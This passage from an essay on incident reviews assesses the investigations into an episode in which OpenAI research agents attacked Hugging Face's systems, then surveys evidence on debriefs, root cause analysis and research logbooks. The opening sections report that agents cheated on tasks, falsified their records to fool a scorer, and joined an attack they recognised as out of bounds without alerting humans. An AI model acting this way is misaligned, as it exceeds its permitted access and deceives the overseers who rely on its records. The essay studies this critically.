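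The plan is less complete as a set of action items, because many entries under "Changes made" describe work OpenAI was still doing, and none has a named owner or a deadline. Some entries can be checked, at least by people inside the company. For example, OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

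OpenAI was also inconsistent about how far it had fallen short. In the technical report it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day it wrote "should" instead of "could". Only "should" admits a failure. However, the summary leaves out the alert of 27 June, which is in the technical report and is the clearest case of staff investigating a warning and deciding to carry on.

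In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the technical report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and included none of the employees' reasoning. The summary does quote the models, but neither document quotes anyone who decided to let a run continue or to restart it, so readers cannot judge whether those decisions made sense at the time.

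### How METR and Redwood worked

The outside researchers agreed seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out to establish:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI had meant to release them
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned, and how their reasoning changed
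- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the evaluation itself contributed to the misbehaviour

OpenAI asked for the last question to be added. The others resemble questions in METR's general proposal for such investigations, but the investigation left out three topics from that proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

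OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May and the attack on its own systems later in July. Nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July, and none of the messages agents exchanged between 26 June and the rebuild.

The researchers expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and the extra time changed what they found. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. The full set of 1.2 million entries arrived late on the last day of the first visit. Most entries were fragments of files, and the full set amounted to more than 70,000 messages and files. In their first draft, the researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

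On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data because, it said, collecting more would take a lot of extra time. By the end of the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts and suspected that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated their analysis and found that the transcripts held only about 30% of that activity. It then invited the investigators back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which it had picked with a simple search for agents that had used the board. That brought the total to about 1,300.

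To check whether the larger set was complete, Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent pick 100 messages at random and look for the transcript each one came from. It found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. The researchers concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That claim is slightly too strong if it rests on this sample alone, because one miss in 100 is also consistent with about 95%, but the coverage was clearly far better than before.

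The larger set also allowed the researchers to correct some mistakes. They had thought a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name. They also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. Both findings came after the two days originally planned for the investigation.

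With the complete set, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. At its height, more than 90% of the agents already active on the board joined in, even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search found no agents that tried to warn a human, though between three and six briefly considered it.

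### What limited the evidence

The researchers could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The precaution was sensible, but it ruled out replays like those of Mythos 5, so the researchers could not test what would have stopped the agents. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the report's version on the forum LessWrong, saw no good reason to permanently bar OpenAI's researchers from the model.

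At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained falsified records of actions. Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases, and their search had missed some cases they knew about. The agents' written reasons for interfering with their records always concerned the automated scorer, not human investigators. That is mildly reassuring, but a record altered to fool a scorer can mislead a person just as well. Engineers reviewing an ordinary outage rarely have to check whether the failed software edited its own log.

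The amount of text was a bigger problem. There were 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked samples of their work by hand. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

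These AI analysts made serious errors. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Wijk calling the AI analysis "very credulous".

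GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, which was a further reason for doubt. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. On this evidence, *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) goes too far in treating the episode as a failed test of the idea that people can use AI to defend themselves against AI. The researchers judged that a similar investigation in the same time would have been completely infeasible without AI help, and most of the errors they describe are signs of carelessness rather than disloyalty. Using a model from another company for part of the reading would have been a useful check because, although it might have made similar mistakes, it would have had no part in the incident.

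### Was the investigation independent?

METR and Redwood took no payment for the work, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI agreed from the start that they could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. In return, the report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

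Most of the removals the authors describe concern commercial secrets. OpenAI removed some details of how it trained and used the main model, and of the size of the agents' budget. It also limited verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the authors paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the authors changed their structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

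In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they do not list those calls.

Critics have objected to these terms. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI dictated the conditions, limited the investigation to the week of the attack and allowed investigators only a few days on its premises. The LessWrong commenter argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse future access if it disliked the result.

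In the same footnote, the investigators say they stand by their conclusions on the seven questions despite these pressures. They also point out that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, let them talk at length with nine of its researchers, and provided more data when they asked for it. They consider this level of access a strong precedent. OpenAI stressed that it had invited the investigators in.

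Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by independence. OpenAI did not employ the researchers, and nothing suggests that it told them what to conclude. Their account of the agents is unflattering, and in places more damaging than OpenAI's own. But OpenAI decided which dates they could examine, supplied all the evidence from its own systems and had to agree to the questions. Those limits probably shaped the report more than the editing did. Even if OpenAI had edited nothing, the report would not have covered the decisions of late May, 27 June and 7 July.

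### Where the accounts differ

Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. The two reports disagree on at least two points.

It is unclear whether the falsified records affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors see. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed did. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues explained whether they do. This matters because OpenAI's new safeguards rely heavily on monitoring what models write and do.

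The accounts also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many had already obtained an answer by cheating, but expected the scorer to reject it because they had not found it in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were found, so the effort could not have improved their scores. OpenAI's summary is closer to Wijk and colleagues' conclusion than its technical report is.

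Each explanation suggests a different fix. Hiding the solutions better would do little about agents that already have them. It would be better to reward agents for reporting that a task is impossible and stopping, which OpenAI says it is now doing more widely.

Hugging Face had published its own technical post-mortem by the end of July. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, an employee who worked on it, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face could study what the agents did on its systems, but presumably could not read their written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues, who could read it, found that agents had often recognised the attack as improper and carried on.

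### The organisation and the model

| Finding | Mainly about | Who established it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings did not reach the leaders who could have acted on them | The organisation | OpenAI |
| OpenAI did not monitor written reasoning in these evaluations | The organisation | OpenAI |
| Many of the evaluation's tasks were probably impossible | The test | Both |
| Agents joined the attack although their reasoning recognised it as out of bounds | The model | Both |
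| Agents falsified some of their records | The model | Wijk and colleagues; OpenAI found attempts but no effect |
| Cheating and unauthorised contact grew worse in training | The model, and how OpenAI trained it | OpenAI |

Outside researchers examined several of the findings about the agents' behaviour, but nobody independently checked OpenAI's findings about the organisation. A sceptical reader would want outside checks more for the latter, because a company has more reason to be lenient about its managers' decisions than about a research model it never planned to sell.

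Neither report explains what happened to the late-May observation, why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue, or who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person had been told. Neither discusses whether deadlines or competition with other labs affected these decisions. An investigator would need interviews and internal messages to answer these questions, because the transcripts of 1,300 agents are not a substitute. Without those answers, it is hard to tell whether the new escalation rules address the cause. If the May team did not know whom to tell, clear rules should help. If the team told someone who was too busy to act or did not want to delay a training run, the new rules could fail for the same reason.

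OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing its response to the early signals, separately from the technical report. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have published the results.

In November OpenAI announced outside assessments of its models and safety features by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had again kept control of much of the access. Apollo's researchers will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information on security or commercial grounds and will choose which employees they speak to. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed in October. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but it took these terms from the announcements. By its account, none of the four assessments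 is meant to examine the decisions OpenAI's staff made between May and July.

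## Do reviews of failure improve performance?

A review can improve performance in two ways. The people who take part may do better next time because they have thought about what they did. The organisation may also fix something, so that the next person who makes the same mistake causes no harm. The best experiments test the first benefit. Post-mortems at technology companies mostly aim at the second, for which the evidence is weaker and comes largely from hospitals.

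### Experiments on debriefs

Researchers often call an after-action review a debrief. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples containing 2,136 people or teams. On average, those who debriefed performed 0.67 standard deviations better than the comparison groups. The paper describes this as an improvement of about 25%, a figure repeated in *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* and other papers.

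The 25% refers to how teams rank against each other, and does not mean 25% fewer errors or 25% faster work. The average team that debriefed scored 0.67 standard deviations above the average team that did not. If scores follow a bell curve, it would outperform about 75% of the teams that did not debrief, which is 25 percentage points more than the 50% expected if debriefing had no effect. Three samples had far larger effects than the rest. Without them, the average effect falls to 0.54 standard deviations, enough to beat about 71% of the comparison group.

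In 29 of the samples, researchers compared people only with their own earlier performance, so practice could explain some of the gain. But the 17 samples with a separate comparison group had a similar average effect, which suggests that practice does not explain all of it. The effect varied more with how researchers measured performance. It was 1.07 standard deviations when someone rated the performance and 0.58 when there was an objective measure, such as a simulator score. Many of the studies did not assign people to groups at random.

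The setting is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to post-mortems. Forty of the 46 samples came from simulations, and more than half were medical. A typical debrief took 18 minutes. The six samples from real work had a slightly smaller average effect of 0.56. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also counted a session as a debrief only if it was non-punitive, dealt with specific events, drew on more than one source of information and had participants work things out for themselves. A post-mortem in which people blamed an engineer would not have qualified, so the average describes only reasonably well-run reviews.

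A larger analysis by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur, published in 2021, covered 61 studies and found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations. The two analyses disagree about what makes a review work better:

- **Records.** Keiser and Arthur found that reviews were particularly effective when participants could consult a video or documents, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021). Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost no difference between debriefs with and without video or similar aids.
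- **Leadership.** Debriefs with a facilitator had three times the effect of those without one in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis, but only two samples lacked a facilitator. Keiser and Arthur found that teams did better when they led their own reviews, while individuals did better with an expert.
- **Structure.** Keiser and Arthur found that it made little difference. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli could not tell, because nearly all their debriefs had at least a moderate amount.

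Teams may not need an outside leader for a debrief. In *Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education* (Boet, Bould and colleagues, 2013), 40 operating-room teams went through a simulated crisis, a debrief and a second simulated crisis. Teams that debriefed themselves improved about as much as teams led by an instructor. The study had no comparison group without a debrief, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

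### Reviewing successes as well as failures

The Army holds after-action reviews after successes too, while technology companies seldom write a post-mortem unless something has gone wrong. *After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) tested whether reviewing successes as well as failures makes a difference, using two companies of soldiers from an elite unit of the Israeli army.

The soldiers were learning to navigate. Each memorised a route, then walked it alone without looking at a map and tried to find about five points along the way. Afterwards, he spent about 15 minutes with a commander. Commanders in one company asked only about failures, as usual, while those in the other also asked which decisions had led to success.

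Over three exercises, the average score rose from 46 to 76 in the company that reviewed both successes and failures, and from 54 to 71 in the company that reviewed only failures. Ellis and Davidi also interviewed soldiers from both companies. Before the change, these soldiers gave about seven causes for a failure and four for a success. A week later, those who had reviewed their successes gave about seven causes for a success too, while the others still gave four.

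The result is promising but fragile. Ellis and Davidi's test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.055, so if the two methods worked equally well, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 5.5% of the time. The company that improved more had started lower, so it had more room to improve. Because each company used only one method, any other difference between the companies could have affected the scores. The army refused to allow a group with no reviews, so the experiment can't show how much either kind of review helped.

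A software team could do the equivalent by reviewing a difficult release that went smoothly, or an outage that engineers ended unusually fast. These reviews take little time and would give investigators some of the information that reviews of failures lack, such as how often people skip a check without causing harm.

### Do organisations learn from their failures?

Other studies follow organisations for years to test whether those that have failed more go on to do better. Most don't record whether anyone held a review, so they measure the effect of experience as a whole, of which reviews are only one part.

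*Failing to Learn?* (Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, 2010) concluded that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that what they learned from failures lasted longer. A University of Colorado Denver press release, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), went further, saying that organisations that fail spectacularly often do better in the long run.

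Such improvement might come from the resources made available after a disaster. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, a commission reviewed 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. A company that gives two engineers an afternoon to review an outage is unlikely to benefit as much.

Surgeons seemed to learn differently. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 operations with a new technology. The surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but learned more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes. (Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which Gino denies. This study was not one of them.)

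Some of these results may come from a flaw in the statistics. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, examined the usual method, which predicts whether the next attempt will fail from two running totals:

chance of failure = *a* + *b* × (past successes) + *c* × (past failures)

If *c* is negative, researchers conclude that the organisation has learned from failing. Bennett and Snyder tried the method on random data in which every attempt had a 1% chance of failing, whatever had happened before. The data contained no learning, but the method usually found strong evidence of learning from failure.

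The attempts after the second failure, up to and including the third, show why. The number of past failures stays at two throughout, while the number of past successes goes up each time. This stretch ends in a failure by definition, as does every other stretch except perhaps the last. The method therefore finds that failure becomes more likely as successes build up, and that each failure brings the risk back down. The running totals also break the assumptions behind the usual significance test, so false results look significant far too often.

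Bennett and Snyder then looked at nearly 112,000 liver transplants in the United States. For newer transplant centres, the usual method showed strong learning from failure, but it showed about twice as much when they replaced the real deaths with random ones. They also tried a method that looks only at recent operations and doesn't have this flaw. If a patient had died within a day of a centre's previous transplant, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.8 percentage points higher (the average risk was 1.1%). Deaths in the nine operations before that made no clear difference.

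Bennett and Snyder list the launch and surgery studies among papers that use similar methods. They did not reanalyse either study, and they stress that the studies' extra controls may have reduced the problem. Their own test could also miss slow improvement, since a hospital that takes a year to change a procedure after a death would show no improvement over the next ten operations. Their paper won an award in 2026 from the journal that published it. Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that, unless researchers correct the flaw, case studies are more informative here than large statistical ones. The case studies mostly find that organisations rarely learn from failure.

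### Airlines and varied causes

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked which failures organisations learn the most from. They studied accidents and less serious incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997, using 23 categories of cause. For each event they calculated a diversity score, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each category's share of the causes. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64, while one with a mechanical, a pilot and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

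Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer accidents and incidents. An increase of one standard deviation in the score for diversity of causes within events was associated with 0.88 fewer per 100,000 departures, against an average of 4.07. Repeated experience of one type of cause generally did not reduce later problems of that type unless each accident had only a single cause. Airlines that flew few types of plane benefited most from variety in causes.

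Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied causes make investigators look beyond the easiest explanation, which is to blame the pilot. An executive described two accidents at one airline in the same year. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice from the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace the covers on an engine part, and both engines lost oil in flight. The accidents looked unrelated until the airline noticed that everyone had been hurrying because managers put so much emphasis on leaving on time.

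Bennett and Snyder also list this study, but the flaw they describe threatens its main finding less, because that finding concerns the variety of causes rather than a running total of failures. Another possible explanation is that airlines that investigate thoroughly may both report more causes and fly more safely, in which case variety would be a sign of good investigation rather than the reason for safer flying. Either way, the finding supports recording several contributing factors and comparing incidents that seem to have nothing in common.

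### When failing makes people learn less

Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach found in 2019 that failure can hinder learning. Across five experiments, 1,674 people answered questions that had only two possible answers. The researchers then told some people that they had been right and others that they had been wrong. Either response revealed the correct answer, but those who had been wrong remembered less on a later test, even when the researchers paid people for learning.

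Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach argue that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure hurts their self-esteem. In support of this, participants learned as much from watching other people fail as from watching them succeed. The surgeons' results fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence because of the possible flaw in the statistics.

These were short quizzes, and nobody discussed the mistakes afterwards. A good review might overcome the problem by directing people's attention back to what happened. Sunkee Lee of Carnegie Mellon University suggests that failure triggers some processes that help learning and others that prevent it, and that their balance depends on the circumstances. This would explain why studies of individuals conflict so sharply. It also gives companies a reason to circulate post-mortems widely, since readers on other teams have less pride at stake than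 the engineers involved.

### Root cause analysis in hospitals

The closest parallel to technology companies' post-mortems is root cause analysis in hospitals. After a serious event, such as an operation on the wrong part of the body, a team interviews staff, looks for causes and recommends changes. Hospitals have used this method widely since the late 1990s.

Albert Wu, Angela Lipshutz and Peter Pronovost reviewed the record of root cause analysis in medicine in 2008 and found little evidence that it made patients safer. Hospitals had carried out thousands of these analyses, but many recommendations were weak or never put into practice, and few hospitals checked whether the changes had worked.

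In a 2017 study, Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues examined what such teams recommended in 302 analyses over eight years at one large teaching hospital. Only 106 of the analyses proposed any solutions. Of the 731 solutions proposed, 20% were training, about 20% were process changes and 15% were reminders to follow an existing policy. Safety specialists consider training and reminders weak because they rely on people to remember and take care. A stronger solution makes the mistake difficult or impossible, for example by giving two tubes connectors that do not fit each other. Several types of event kept happening despite repeated analyses.

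That is discouraging, but the analyses may still have been useful. Kellogg and colleagues had no comparison hospital, so they could not tell whether this hospital would have had even more of these events without the analyses. Two events of the same type can also have different causes.

Farhad Peerally and colleagues, also writing in 2017, thought much of the trouble came from how hospitals use the method. Hospitals tend to look for a single cause, investigate each event separately and let internal politics influence the report. Their recommendations often cover only what one hospital can change, even when the fault is in equipment that many hospitals buy.

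Technology companies have one clear advantage over hospitals, which is that an engineer can often make a mistake impossible by changing some code, while a hospital may have to redesign a device or change the habits of hundreds of staff. GitLab's plan to test its backups automatically was a stronger fix than telling engineers to be careful. But companies can also fall back on training and reminders. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It* describes a manufacturing executive who read the review of a project that had already stumbled twice and realised the team was "discovering" the same mistakes again.

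### How much can one event teach?

Reviewers usually have only one accident to study, or none. In their 1991 paper "Learning from samples of one or fewer", James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz treated each event as a single draw from all the things that could have happened. An organisation that looks only at what happened may learn the wrong lesson, because the outcome of a decision doesn't always show whether the decision was good.

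They described two ways to learn more from so little. One is to examine the event in more detail, since a single accident contains many smaller decisions and results, and people with different jobs and interests will notice different things about it. The other is to study near misses and imagine how things might have gone.

A near miss can support opposite conclusions, though. If two planes almost collide, the airline could decide that its system is dangerous, or that it is safe because the pilots avoided a crash. NASA had to make this kind of judgement in October 2002, when foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis and struck one of its boosters. Atlantis returned safely and NASA kept flying. Three months later, foam from the same part of the tank fatally damaged Columbia.

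March and colleagues also warned that a group can agree on a clear account of an event, which helps its members act together, and still be wrong about the cause. The same may be true of a post-mortem that everyone signs off.

A single failure can greatly change an estimate of how risky something is. Suppose a company thinks its new rocket is equally likely to have a failure rate of one in 100 launches or one in 1,000. Twenty successful launches would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 45%, but a failure on the first launch would raise it from 50% to 91% (0.01 ÷ 0.011). A single failure is much less informative about its cause, since many explanations may fit it equally well.

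It is also hard to tell whether the repair worked. If a fault causes one outage a year on average, at random times, and the team's repair does nothing, there is still a 37% chance (e⁻¹) that the next year will pass without a repeat. It would take three years without a repeat to bring that chance down to 5%, and few software systems stay the same for that long.

### How well do these results apply to software and AI?

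Debriefs seem to work best when the same people soon repeat a similar task, which is much more common among soldiers and simulator teams than in an AI lab.

| Setting | When a similar task comes up again | Who has to learn | What usually follows a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and simulated crises | Within hours or days | The people in the review | Another attempt |
| Surgery | Often, with different patients | The surgeon and the team | The next operation, sometimes with a new procedure |
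| Rocket launches | After weeks or months | A large organisation and its suppliers | Redesign and more checks |
| Software services | Daily, but the same failure seldom recurs | Anyone who might change the service | Repairs to code, alerts and procedures |
| AI models | Daily, but often with a newer model | The staff who train, test and release models | Retraining, new tests or new restrictions |

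The experiments therefore apply most directly to practice drills, in which engineers respond to a simulated outage and then discuss it. They also give some reason to expect that people who take part in a post-mortem will handle the next incident better. They provide almost no evidence about action items, from which companies hope to get most of the benefit.

AI research is even further from the settings in these studies. Schulze, Barlow and Angus, in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, point out that most evidence for learning from failure comes from places where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. They say it is uncertain whether organisations learn in the same way when experiments fail often and for unclear reasons, and suggest that failures might sometimes make later success less likely.

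Direct studies of software teams are scarce. In 2009 Finn Olav Bjørnson, Alf Inge Wang and Erik Arisholm ran a controlled experiment on small software teams reviewing a project without an experienced facilitator. They compared a standard method, which draws causes as branches on a fixed diagram, with a looser one that also required more of each participant. Teams using the looser method came up with more possible causes and more specific ideas for improvement. The researchers did not measure whether the teams then wrote better software.

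No published trial seems to have compared the later reliability of software teams that held post-mortems with that of similar teams that did not, and no AI lab appears to have tested its reviews this way. Anthropic's retraining experiment after the Mythos 5 incidents is useful evidence that a particular repair helps, but it can't show whether a smaller investigation would have found the same repair.

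### A study that could settle the question

A company with hundreds of software teams could run a trial to test whether post-mortems improve performance. All teams would still review the most serious incidents. For moderate ones, the company would randomly assign half the teams to hold full post-mortems. The other teams would fix the immediate fault and spend the same number of hours on any reliability work they chose. Keeping the hours equal would separate the benefit of the review from the benefit of the extra engineering time.

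The main outcome should be downtime recorded by automatic monitors. The number of incidents teams report would be a poor measure because, as in Edmondson's hospitals, a good review process might lead staff to report more. People who did not know which policy a team followed could also judge whether each later incident repeated an earlier one.

If teams average four monitored incidents a year and the company wants to detect a 20% reduction, the number of teams needed under each policy is roughly

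7.84 × (4 + 3.2) ÷ (4 − 3.2)² ≈ 88

where 7.84 is the standard figure for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that all teams are equally prone to incidents. If the counts vary more, with a variance three times the mean, the company would need about 265 teams under each policy. Microsoft's cloud platform, with at least 468 services, is about the right size.

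Companies that will not run a randomised trial could still learn something from their records. Bennett and Snyder suggest testing whether a management practice changes how strongly past failures predict later results, leaving the number of past successes out of the calculation. This would be weaker evidence than a trial, because teams that choose to hold more reviews may differ in other ways.

No AI lab has hundreds of comparable models, but a lab can rerun the situations in which a model failed. It could take 100 cases of misbehaviour, randomly assign half to investigators for a full review and half to engineers for a quick fix, and give both groups the same number of hours. Other staff would then write new situations similar to each case and measure how often the repaired model misbehaves in them. If it misbehaved less often after full reviews than after quick fixes, the lab would have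 direct evidence that finding the causes was worth the effort.

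## How do research groups learn from projects that failed?

Engineers reviewing an outage know how the service should behave, because it was working the day before. A failed research project has no working state to restore, since the group was trying to do something new that may have been impossible.

A good decision can also end in failure. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of producing something worth $20 million. Such projects return $2 million each on average, although nine in ten fail. A manager who treats every failure as a mistake will push researchers towards safer and less valuable work. It is fairer to ask whether the project was worth trying given what the group knew at the time, and whether the group could have discovered sooner that it had failed.

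A group may agree that its project failed without knowing why. The idea may have been wrong, the group may have carried it out badly, or the test may have been unable to detect success. Suppose researchers think an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a wrong idea never works. If their project has a 90% chance of showing that a right idea works, a failure cuts the chance that the idea is right to about 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If mistakes or a weak test reduce that 90% to 40%, a failure only cuts the chance that the idea is right to 37.5% (0.3 ÷ 0.8). Other researchers therefore learn little about an idea from the failure of a badly run project.

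### Retrospectives and running logs

The usual method is a retrospective held when the project ends. Collier, DeMarco and Fearey published a thorough five-step version in 1996, which starts with a confidential survey and ends with an open letter. They warned that it works only if managers are sincerely committed to learning. *Postmortem* (Birk, Dingsoyr and Stålhane, 2002) recommends a lighter version that suits small and medium-sized companies because it takes little effort. Participants write what went well and badly on notes, group them, and draw the causes of the main problems as branches on a diagram.

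Both versions rely on people's memories. PMI's *A real-life approach to lessons learned* reports that when the instrument maker MDS Sciex first tried reviewing its projects at the end, staff mostly recalled the last few months, and the lessons of the early phases were largely lost. The reviews produced a database of more than 1,200 entries on topics ranging from software to technical writing, and the teams struggled to agree on which mattered most.

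A group can instead keep a log while it works, as GitLab's engineers did during their outage, so that hindsight cannot affect it. If its members record their reasons and predictions, a reviewer can later judge whether a bet was sensible when the group made it.

### Meta's OPT-175B logbook

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, with a 114-page logbook its engineers had kept during training. The project succeeded only after many failures. Meta explained in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it wanted other researchers to be able to build on the work and see how much computing and human effort it had taken.

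Susan Zhang was one of five engineers who had about 1,000 GPUs, the chips that do the calculations, for three months. They expected the training itself to take 33 days. *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) summarises a talk in which Zhang described about ten false starts in the first month.

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the problems in the model's final training run. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a chapter from an engineering course, uses the project's logbook to describe much of what the paper leaves out.

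| Subject | In the paper | Added by the logbook |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts | Little | A bug in the code that splits calculations across GPUs wasted some early runs, and the team abandoned its first full-scale attempt, run 11, for run 12 |
| Hardware failures | At least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 machines taken out of service | Which machine failed, and what the engineers did about it |
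| Changes during training | What the team changed and whether it helped | Why the team tried each change |
| Cost | The number of GPUs and the carbon footprint | Idle machines cost $2,500 an hour |

Someone who read only the paper would know which settings worked, but not that a bug spoiled some of the experiments. The logbook also gives a better idea of the expense. According to *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the model, the final effort lasted 63 days, nearly twice the 33 days of training the team had planned. At $2,500 an hour, the extra 30 days would have cost about $1.8 million.

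Someone still has to analyse the log. When training became unstable, the team usually lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Training recovered, but because the team did both at once, the recoveries alone can't show how much the lower rate helped. In Teague's account, Google overcame similar instability in its PaLM model by restarting and skipping a few batches of data.

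A cause that was present throughout a project is also hard to find in its log. The OPT team stored the model's weights in FP16, a 16-bit number format with a narrow range. Software had to keep rescaling the numbers to fit, and training tended to fail when the scaling factor collapsed to zero. According to Teague's notes, not using bfloat16, a format with a much wider range, was an oversight. BigScience, an open research project, had encountered similar instability in 2021 and chose bfloat16 for its large model, BLOOM. Comparing the two projects' logs suggests a possible cause that would be hard to see in either log alone.

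Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, thought notes like those in Meta's logbook might prove more useful to researchers than the model itself, according to UC Irvine's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI*. Connor Leahy, a founder of the open-source group EleutherAI, told IEEE Spectrum that the logbook's release was unprecedented as far as he knew. Meta may not have been first, since ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) also lists BigScience's records of its 2021 experiments. That list has six public logbooks, none from later than 2023.

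Some newer projects have been similarly open. Marin, an AI lab that began at Stanford in 2025, posts its experiments publicly as it runs them, including those that fail. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (August 2026) contains practical lessons from training runs on the laboratory's supercomputers.

In October 2025 Hugging Face described its own mistakes in a long guide to training language models. After its SmolLM3 model had trained on a trillion tokens, engineers noticed that it was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. They traced this to a bug in the code that splits calculations across GPUs, and started again. A bug in the same kind of code had wasted some of Meta's training runs four years earlier. Meta's experience was a good reason to test that code early, even if the two bugs had little else in common.

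### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research wanted to build a system that never, as far as anyone could tell, described someone getting hurt. One language model continued a story, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to reject any continuation that contained an injury. Contractors, helped by software that suggested wording changes, looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers then trained the classifier on what they found. This is called adversarial training. Redwood thought that if the project had worked, it would have been the first demonstration of a neural network avoiding a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability.

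Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) reported that the training doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the software and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Four months later the group published a much less favourable review, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. (The username belongs to Daniel Ziegler, the first author of the paper.)

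The classifier still missed injuries in randomly chosen stories, and adversarial training had not made these misses rarer. A colleague took only about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The classifier had not even learned from the contractors' examples. In the training set, 79% of the rewrites that contractors made with the software contained injuries, but the classifier rated more than 99% of a separate set of rewrites as more likely harmless than not.

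dmz put the failure down to several choices:

- Redwood had asked contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible, so they produced borderline cases, and the model never trained on the worst ones.
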